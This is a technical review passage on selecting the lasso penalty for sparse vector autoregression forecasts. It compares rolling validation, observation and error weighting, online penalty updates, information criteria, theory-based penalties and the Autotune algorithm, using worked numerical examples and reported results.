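*Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019) gives an example of a window that was too short. Its models of US fixed investment lost accuracy during the crisis with a 13-year window and improved with a 16-year window. The paper suggests treating the window length as another tuning parameter.

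Rolling validation can compare window lengths along with penalties, but five lengths and ten penalties make 50 candidates. Each length also needs its own penalty grid, because the best λ for a summed loss grows with the square root of the number of rows. If the series changed recently, most validation errors come from before the change, so validation favours a long window even though a short one might be better.

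A gentler option is to keep all the data and give old observations less weight. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, multiply each observation by a decay factor once for each period of its age. With a factor of 0.95, an observation 14 periods old is multiplied by about 0.49, so it counts about a quarter as much in the sum of squares. They average forecasts made with several factors, ranging from 0.975 to 1 for light weighting and from 0.95 to 1 for heavy weighting.

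The simulations covered nine combinations of sample size and number of predictors. When the coefficients changed over time, light weighting lowered the lasso's MSFE in seven of the nine, by 5% at most, while heavy weighting raised it in all nine. When the coefficients stayed constant, both kinds of weighting made the lasso worse in every combination.

Weighting also made the lasso's forecasts worse on real data. In 8,659 monthly forecasts of returns on 28 Dow Jones stocks, its MSFE was 61.8 without weights, 63.2 with light weights and 69.1 with heavy ones. Chudik and colleagues recommend using equal weights to select variables and unequal weights only to estimate their coefficients. That advice suits their own method, which tests predictors one at a time. The lasso selects variables and estimates coefficients in a single step, and when they split it into two steps, its forecasts were generally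 worse than when they used weighted data for both.

### Giving recent errors more weight

The forecaster can also weight the validation errors used to choose λ, regardless of which data the models are fitted to. Plain rolling validation counts every error equally. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves that a rolling procedure of this kind selects the better of two estimators as data accumulate, under conditions that include independent noise and an unchanging relationship between predictors and target. When the relationship changes, equal weighting can let old errors outweigh recent ones in the choice of λ.

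*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) studies weighting validation errors by age, with the weight multiplied by ρ for each step back in time. At ρ = 1 all errors count equally, and at ρ = 0 only the latest one counts. Baranovski derives an upper bound on how much worse the selected model can be than the best one. One part of the bound, due to drift, shrinks as weight moves towards recent errors. Another part, due to noise, is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared weights, so it is √K times larger with all the weight on the last of K errors than with equal weights.

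A series with T = 100 has 33 training forecasts. If the weights on their errors halve every eight quarters, the weighted average is as noisy as an equally weighted average of about 21 errors, a moderate loss of precision. Using only the latest error would mean choosing λ from a single number.

Baranovski got opposite results on two real data sets. In US earnings data from 1975 to 2025, sex was the best single predictor of hourly pay until 1982, and education was the best from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers per year, using only the latest error caught the change first. Weights that halved every five years caught it in 1988, and equal weights in 1990. With 100 or fewer workers per year, using only the latest error did three to four times worse than the halving weights.

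In monthly US flight data, departure hour was the best predictor of delays in 137 of 186 months, and other predictors led only briefly. Choosing the penalty by the latest validation error made the model follow these brief changes. Weighting past errors equally worked best when there were at least 250 flights a month.

Recent errors therefore deserve extra weight when a change lasts and each period has many observations. A quarterly VAR has only one date per quarter, which is a reason to reduce the weight on older errors slowly, if at all. The evidence is also indirect, because Baranovski chose between regressions on different single predictors, not between values of λ, and his theory assumes independent observations.

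### Choosing λ again or adjusting it at every step

BigVAR can choose λ again after every hold-out forecast, but this responds slowly to a break in the series. If the selection uses the latest 37 errors, 19 quarters must pass before most of them come from after the break. Meanwhile, each new error can change the chosen λ by chance.

Nicholson and Yan (2020), in *An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure*, instead adjust λ slightly after each forecast. They forecast one series from its own lags and those of outside series. They choose the starting λ by rolling validation because they found that the results depended heavily on it.

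The method uses the fact that the lasso's nonzero coefficients change in a straight line with λ as long as the same predictors stay in the model. Let Z hold the past values of those predictors, one column each, let y hold the past targets, and let v hold the signs of the coefficients. The coefficients are then

$$b(\lambda) = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}(Z^\top y - \lambda v)$$

If z holds the latest predictor values, raising λ by one lowers the forecast by $g = z^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} v$. Write e for the forecast minus the outcome. The squared error e² then has slope −2λge with respect to log λ, and a step of size η down that slope gives the update

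$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t \exp(2\eta\,\lambda_t\, g\, e)$$

Working with log λ keeps the penalty positive. In the single-predictor example from the first section, the squared values summed to 100 and λ = 12 gave a coefficient of 0.18. If the latest predictor value is 2, the forecast is 0.36 and g = 0.02. With η = 0.1, an outcome of 0.10 raises λ to 12.15 because the forecast was 0.26 too high, and an outcome of 1.10 lowers λ to 11.58 because the forecast was too low. Most of any single error is noise, so the steps must be small for the noise to average out.

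Nicholson and Yan also try Newton's method, which sets the step size from the curvature of the error instead of η. Their derivation gives a change in log λ of −e/(e − λg), but their printed formula omits the minus sign. The curvature can also be negative, and the step then moves λ in the wrong direction. In the example with e = 0.26, λg is 0.24 and Newton's method would cut λ almost to zero, although a larger λ would have forecast better. The gradient version is safer to program.

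The table gives each method's hold-out MSFE relative to the lasso with a fixed λ. The simulation column averages 100 series of 250 observations, and the other columns cover three US series.

| λ in the hold-out period | Simulation | Federal funds rate | Consumer prices | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chosen again at each step | 0.992 | 1.014 | 1.074 | 1.075 |
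| Gradient updates | 0.981 | 0.884 | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| Newton updates | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.930 |

The simulation has standard errors of about 0.002, so the 2% gain from gradient updates is real. But the simulated series were stationary, so the simulation doesn't show how the updates perform when a series has breaks. The gain may arise because the updates can raise λ by the factor of about 1.3 that the larger hold-out fits need.

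The US series are a more relevant test because their volatility was unusually high in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Each model had 1,068 possible predictors. Nicholson and Yan chose λ using forecasts from 1988 to 1997, then measured accuracy on 90 forecasts from 1997 to 2019. For all three series, choosing λ again gave less accurate forecasts than leaving it fixed, and gradient updates gave more accurate ones.

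No standard errors are reported for these series. By the paired formula in the section on short series, the gains from gradient updates are roughly 0.9 to 1.7 standard errors each, and the losses from choosing the penalty again are at most 1.3 standard errors. All three comparisons point the same way, but they are not independent tests because they cover the same years and the same economy.

The learning rate η is another weakness, because Nicholson and Yan set it to 0.1 by hand, a value they describe as relatively high. Its effect depends on the units of the data, since multiplying the target series by 10 makes the exponent in the update 100 times larger. A forecaster who tries several values of η should compare them on the training period.

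Over 76 forecasts, gradient updating took 359 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,307 for rolling validation. Part of the speedup comes from an algorithm that adds the new observation to the existing solution and tracks which coefficients enter or leave, instead of solving the lasso again. The method still needs rolling validation to choose the starting value of λ. It takes longer than keeping λ fixed but less time than choosing it again at every step.

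Monti, Anagnostopoulos and Montana (2016), in *Adaptive regularization for Lasso models in the context of non-stationary data streams*, tested a similar update on simulated data with breaks. The data had 300 observations and 20 predictors, and switched every 100 observations between a regime where 80% of the predictors mattered and one where 20% did. Their method, which also gives old observations less weight in the fit, had an average error of 0.47. A single λ chosen by ten-fold cross-validation on all the data gave 0.58, and cross-validation within each regime, which requires knowing the break dates, gave 0.51.

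The reported standard errors are 0.04 to 0.05, so the lead over the single λ is less than two standard errors. The updated λ also lagged just after each break, when a forecaster most needs it to change. When the model is empty, the slope doesn't show which way to move λ, so Monti and colleagues use the predictor most strongly related to the target to decide. Without such a rule, λ could get stuck at a value that keeps the model empty.

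*Debias Online Expectile Regression for High-Dimensional Stream Data and Statistic Inference* (2026) also avoids choosing λ again as data arrive. It selects λ by five-fold cross-validation on the first batch, then applies the square-root rescaling described for short series as more batches arrive. The rescaling cannot respond to a break because it depends only on the number of observations, not on later forecast errors.

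## Can the penalty be set without rolling validation?

Nicholson and Yan's online updates still need rolling validation to set their starting λ. Other methods choose λ from the fit to the whole sample, a theoretical formula, or an estimate of the noise, without forecasting held-out observations.

### Information criteria

An information criterion adds a charge for model size to the error on the fitting data. For one equation with n observations, let RSS(λ) be the lasso's sum of squared errors and d(λ) the number of nonzero coefficients. The Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) are

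$$\mathrm{AIC}(\lambda) = n\log \mathrm{RSS}(\lambda) + 2\,d(\lambda), \qquad \mathrm{BIC}(\lambda) = n\log \mathrm{RSS}(\lambda) + d(\lambda)\log n$$

The extended BIC, which Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen proposed in 2008, adds a penalty of $2\gamma\log\binom{q}{d}$ to BIC. The binomial coefficient counts the models that use d of the q predictors, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With many predictors there are many models of each size, and some fit well by chance.

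The forecaster fits the lasso once per candidate and keeps the λ with the lowest criterion value. Ten candidates need ten fits, compared with 330 for rolling validation when T = 100.

*Tuning parameter selection in econometrics* (2024) notes that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the lasso's degrees of freedom. Searching through all q predictors adds flexibility that the count leaves out, but shrinking the selected coefficients makes the fit less flexible, and the two effects cancel on average. The proofs treat the predictors as fixed, so the count is only an approximation in a VAR.

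This table shows both criteria for the constructed example from the first section, with 196 observations, five useful predictors and 75 useless ones. It uses expected values and the logarithm of RSS/n, which lowers every entry by the same constant.

| λ | Nonzero coefficients | AIC | BIC | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 57 | 319 | 1.41 |
| 14 | 29 | 17 | 111 | 1.11 |
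| 21 | 15 | 18 | 67 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 8 | 23 | 48 | 1.12 |
| 42 | 3 | 33 | 42 | 1.18 |
| Above λ_max | 0 | 41 | 41 | 1.23 |

AIC selects λ = 14, which forecasts almost as well as the best penalty. BIC selects the empty model, whose error is 12% higher than the lowest. BIC adds 5.3 for each coefficient, and shrinkage has already worsened the fit of every model with lags. A least-squares model with only the five useful predictors would have a BIC of 21, well below the empty model's 41. Forecasters who use BIC therefore often refit the selected predictors by least squares before computing RSS.

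Both criteria fail when an equation has at least as many coefficients as observations. As λ approaches zero, the lasso then fits the data perfectly, and its residuals shrink in proportion to λ. Each halving of λ lowers n log RSS by 2n log 2, or about 1.4n, without limit. The penalty for model size is bounded because the lasso never keeps more than n coefficients, so both criteria select the smallest λ if the grid extends close enough to zero. The extended BIC's additional penalty is also bounded, so the same failure occurs at a smaller λ. Stopping the grid early avoids a perfect fit, but the stopping point then determines which λ is chosen.

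*Autotune* shows that AIC and BIC both overfit in a simulated regression with 80 observations and 750 predictors, five of which matter. The paper attributes this to the criteria's derivation, which assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows. It also cites evidence that extended criteria have not improved on BIC for time series.

### A penalty from theory

The theoretical approach sets λ just high enough to remove coefficients that reflect only noise. For a useless standardised predictor, the sum S in the soft-thresholding formula consists of noise with a standard deviation of about σ√n, where σ² is the noise variance. The largest of q such sums is about σ√(2n log q), so a penalty at that level removes nearly all useless predictors. With averaged errors, the same penalty is

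$$\lambda \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log q}{n}}$$

In the constructed example, σ√(2n log q) is 14 × √(2 log 80), or about 41. At that penalty the lasso keeps on average only 0.2 of the 75 useless predictors. But it also drops about half of the useful ones, and its error on new data is 1.18 instead of 1.10.

In 2015, Sumanta Basu and George Michailidis, and separately Anders Kock and Laurent Callot, proved error bounds for the lasso in stable VARs with normal noise, using penalties of order √(log q / T). These bounds hold even when the coefficients outnumber the observations. However, the constants in front of the square root depend on unknown quantities. Kock, Pedersen and Sørensen (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Tuning Parameter Selection for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* that Basu and Michailidis's penalty depends on the true coefficients, which the forecaster is trying to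 estimate. Kock and Callot's depends on the true covariances of the series and the noise.

Constants of this kind have to allow for dependence over time, because strongly dependent observations carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Basu and Matteson describe a measure based on the spectral density, which shows how a series' variance is spread across frequencies. Stronger dependence concentrates the variance in a narrower band and raises the peak of the density. If each value is 0.5 times the previous one plus noise, the peak is three times as high as for an independent series with the same variance. If the multiplier is 0.9, the peak is 19 times as high.

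### Estimating the unknown constants

Kock, Pedersen and Sørensen replace the unknown constants with quantities computed from the data. For k series and p lags, they set one overall penalty level:

$$\lambda^* = 2c\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2k^2p}\right), \qquad c = 1.1, \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{\log\max(n,\,kp)}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the normal distribution. Dividing γ by 2k²p spreads a small error probability over all the coefficients and both signs. Each coefficient also has its own weight, which the algorithm estimates in steps:

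1. Set each weight to the square root of the average of the squared target times the squared predictor.
2. Fit the lasso with these weights and compute the residuals.
3. Recompute the weights with squared residuals in place of squared targets, and fit again.

Kock and colleagues repeat the third step 15 times, although they found five updates are enough. The weight estimates how much a coefficient's sum S would vary if it contained only noise. No measure of dependence is needed because the noise can't be predicted from the past, so its products with past values are uncorrelated over time.

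They prove that the estimation error is at most of order √(s log(kn)/n), where s is the largest number of nonzero coefficients in any equation. This matches the best available results for penalties with known constants. The proof assumes a stable VAR with a fixed number of lags, noise without very heavy tails, and few nonzero coefficients per equation. Even with normal noise, (log k)^6.67 must become small relative to n. This quantity is about 37,000 for 128 series, so the theorem, which is asymptotic, guarantees little for a few hundred months of data.

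The formula also gives heavy penalties. With 20 series, four lags, 196 observations and noise of variance one, it gives a λ of about 67 in the units of the constructed example. That is more than three times the best λ for forecasting and would set almost all of the model's coefficients to zero.

Kock and colleagues compared the method with two variants in seven simulated designs, with 16 to 128 series, 100 to 1,000 observations and 1,000 data sets each. The post-lasso refits the selected predictors by least squares. The square-root lasso minimises the square root of the average squared error, so that its penalty does not depend on the noise level. Neither variant was best throughout:

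- When each series depended only on its own past and the noise was unrelated across series, refitting estimated the coefficients very accurately.
- When the noise of different series had a correlation of 0.9, refitting did worse, because the one useful predictor was hard to tell from the others.
- When the noise variance changed over time, the square-root lasso could lose a lot of accuracy.

They also forecast 127 monthly US series one month ahead over ten years. At every lag length they tried, the square-root lasso's average error was 3% to 4% below that of the weighted lasso with one lag. The error of least squares with one lag was 40% above the weighted lasso's. Neither the simulations nor the application included BIC or cross-validation, so they do not show whether the method forecasts better than a lasso tuned by either.

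### Estimating the noise during the fit

The Autotune algorithm also uses the link between λ and the noise, but it finds λ during a single lasso fit. It treats each series separately:

1. Set the noise variance to the variance of the target and λ to half of λ_max.
2. Update every coefficient once by soft-thresholding.
3. For each predictor, compute the partial residuals, which are the target minus the contributions of all the other predictors. Rank the predictors by the size of these residuals.
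4. Add predictors to a least-squares regression in that order until one fails an F-test, for example at the 1% level. Use the regression's error variance as the new noise variance, and change λ in proportion.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tests select no new predictors. Then fix λ and finish the fit.

Once the lasso has converged, a predictor with a larger coefficient always has larger partial residuals, so the ranking puts the strongest predictors first. The least-squares regression matters because the lasso's own residuals include the signal that shrinkage removed, so using them overestimates the noise and makes the penalty too heavy. *Autotune* identifies this bias in the method of Kock and colleagues.

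The steps imply a simple formula for the final penalty:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max} \times \frac{\text{estimated noise variance}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

In the constructed example, λ_max is about 58 and noise makes up 81% of the target's variance. The formula gives about 24 if the tests find all the useful predictors and 29 if they find none, both close to the best value of 21.

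Autotune does less well when the past predicts a series strongly. In the BigVAR guide's example, λ_max is 4.146 and about 15% of the variance remains unexplained, so the formula gives about 0.3. Rolling validation chose 0.0276, less than a tenth of that. This agrees with the paper's finding that Autotune starts to lose accuracy when the signal is strong relative to the noise. The final λ is also sensitive to the factor of one half, which was set by hand, and the algorithm has not yet been proved to converge to a good value.

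Their VAR simulations used one lag, 5 to 30 series and 100 or 200 observations. In one design, each series depended on its own past with a coefficient of 0.5. In the other, the series formed pairs, with all four coefficients in each pair set to 0.3. They compared autotune with rolling validation over consecutive blocks, AIC, BIC and the method of Kock and colleagues. Autotune estimated the coefficients more accurately than all of them when there were many series, and about equally well when there were fewer. Some of the other methods did no better than setting every coefficient to zero.

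Autotune was 60 to 175 times faster than rolling validation and 30 to 80 times faster than the method of Kock and colleagues. The reported results from these simulations are for estimation and selection, not forecast errors. Every equation also had fewer coefficients than observations, so the results do not cover equations with more coefficients than observations, which cause forecasters the most trouble.

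The paper reports prediction errors for a stock-market regression. The target is the daily change in the Dow Jones index in 2008, and the predictors are the same-day changes in 492 stocks, so this is not a forecast. Each method fitted the first 150 to 210 days and predicted the remaining days of the year. The table gives each method's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting zero.

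| Days in the fit | Autotune | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, one-standard-error rule | AIC and BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.749 | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.832 |
| 180 | 0.343 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 210 | 0.332 | 0.397 | 0.379 | 0.397 |

On all seven splits, Autotune's error was 7% to 26% lower than that of cross-validation with the minimum-error λ. The one-standard-error rule also beat the minimum-error λ every time, which suggests that cross-validation penalised too little here. But the splits share most of their days, so they provide little more evidence than a single test.

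### What theory says about validation

For independent data, there is a proof that cross-validation chooses a reasonable λ. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, show that with K-fold tuning and normal noise the lasso's estimation error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log q}{n}} \times \sqrt{\log(qn)}$$

The first factor is the best rate that any method can achieve. The second, about 3.1 for q = 80 and n = 196, is the possible loss from using cross-validation. The bound covers cases with far more predictors than observations and allows a grid whose smallest penalty shrinks like 1/n.

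The proof was difficult because cross-validation tends to choose small penalties. Standard arguments require λ to exceed the largest noise sum (about 41 in the constructed example). In most of the simulations by Chetverikov and colleagues, cross-validation chose a λ below the largest noise sum in more than 99% of the samples. They therefore had to prove separately that the lasso stays fairly sparse at small penalties. Their bound on the number of nonzero coefficients is s times several logarithmic factors.

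The same simulations compared five-fold cross-validation with a theoretical penalty that used the true noise level. The samples had 100 or 400 observations and 40, 100 or 400 predictors, four of which mattered. The error under cross-validation was close to the lowest that any λ on the grid achieved. The theoretical penalty gave a much larger error in most cases, and it did better only on the sum of absolute coefficient errors with 100 observations and 400 predictors. A penalty with a better theoretical rate can therefore give a larger error in samples of this size.

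There is much less theory for dependent data. Kock and colleagues observe that papers on the lasso for time series usually prove results for an ideal λ and then choose λ by cross-validation or an information criterion, without showing that the chosen λ meets the proof's conditions. They describe their algorithm as the first data-driven rule with guarantees for dependent data. The stability theorem from the previous section covers a rolling scheme, but it does not give an error bound for a VAR whose λ comes from rolling validation.

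### Why a good forecast does not certify the links

Many researchers read the nonzero coefficients of a sparse VAR as links, such as which gene regulates another or which bank's losses spread. With the λ that forecasts best, the model usually keeps too many nonzero coefficients. Chetverikov and colleagues found that the cross-validated lasso typically kept between five and 30 predictors when only four mattered.

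The cause is the trade-off described in the first section. A penalty heavy enough to remove every useless predictor would shrink the useful coefficients too much, so the forecast error is lowest when some useless predictors remain in the model.

More data does not solve the problem. With uncorrelated predictors, a useless one survives with probability

$$2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right)\right]$$

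This probability falls to zero only if λ grows faster than √n. But *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap* (2025) proves that, with summed errors, the λ from K-fold cross-validation grows no faster than √n. In the constructed example, the best λ for forecasting settles near 1.3√n as n grows, and about 14 of the 75 useless predictors stay in the model however long the series is.

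The table below gives expected results for each rule with the original 196 observations.

| Rule | λ | Useful predictors kept (of 5) | Useless predictors kept (of 75) | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 14 | 4.9 | 24 | 1.11 |
| Lowest forecast error | 21 | 4.7 | 10 | 1.10 |
| Autotune | 24–29 | 4.1–4.5 | 3–7 | 1.10–1.12 |
| Theoretical noise level | 41 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.18 |
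| Kock and colleagues, 20 series | 67 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.23 |
| BIC | Above λ_max | 0 | 0 | 1.23 |

The useful effects in this example are weak, at three standard errors each. If they were twice as strong, a λ of 41 would keep all five useful predictors and almost no useless ones. But the penalty would also halve each coefficient, so the error on new data would be 1.25, compared with 1.10 at the best λ for forecasting. Refitting the selected predictors by least squares would lower the error to about 1.04.

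Correlated predictors weaken the connection further. Suppose a series depends on one predictor with a coefficient of 0.5, and a second predictor has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. If the noise has variance one, a model that uses the second predictor instead of the first has an MSFE only 2.4% higher. By the calculation in the section on short series, the wrong model would have the lower MSFE over 100 forecasts about a quarter of the time. Neighbouring lags and related economic indicators often have correlations this high.

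Basu and Matteson make the same distinction, noting that good forecasts are possible without consistent estimates of the whole system's structure, and that shrinkage methods that don't set coefficients exactly to zero often forecast best.

Researchers who want to identify links between series can use a criterion that favours smaller models. *On Conditional Independence Graph Learning From Multi-Attribute Gaussian Dependent Time Series* (Tugnait, 2025) uses BIC to choose the penalties when estimating which series are related after accounting for all the others. Another option is to test each coefficient after the fit. The debiased lasso corrects the coefficients for shrinkage and uses an estimate of the noise to give each one a p-value. In *Autotune*'s simulations with independent observations, this test kept the false positive rate below 5% and found nearly as many real effects as it did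 with a noise estimate based on the true predictors. Kock and colleagues say their error bounds could be used to develop similar tests for large VARs.
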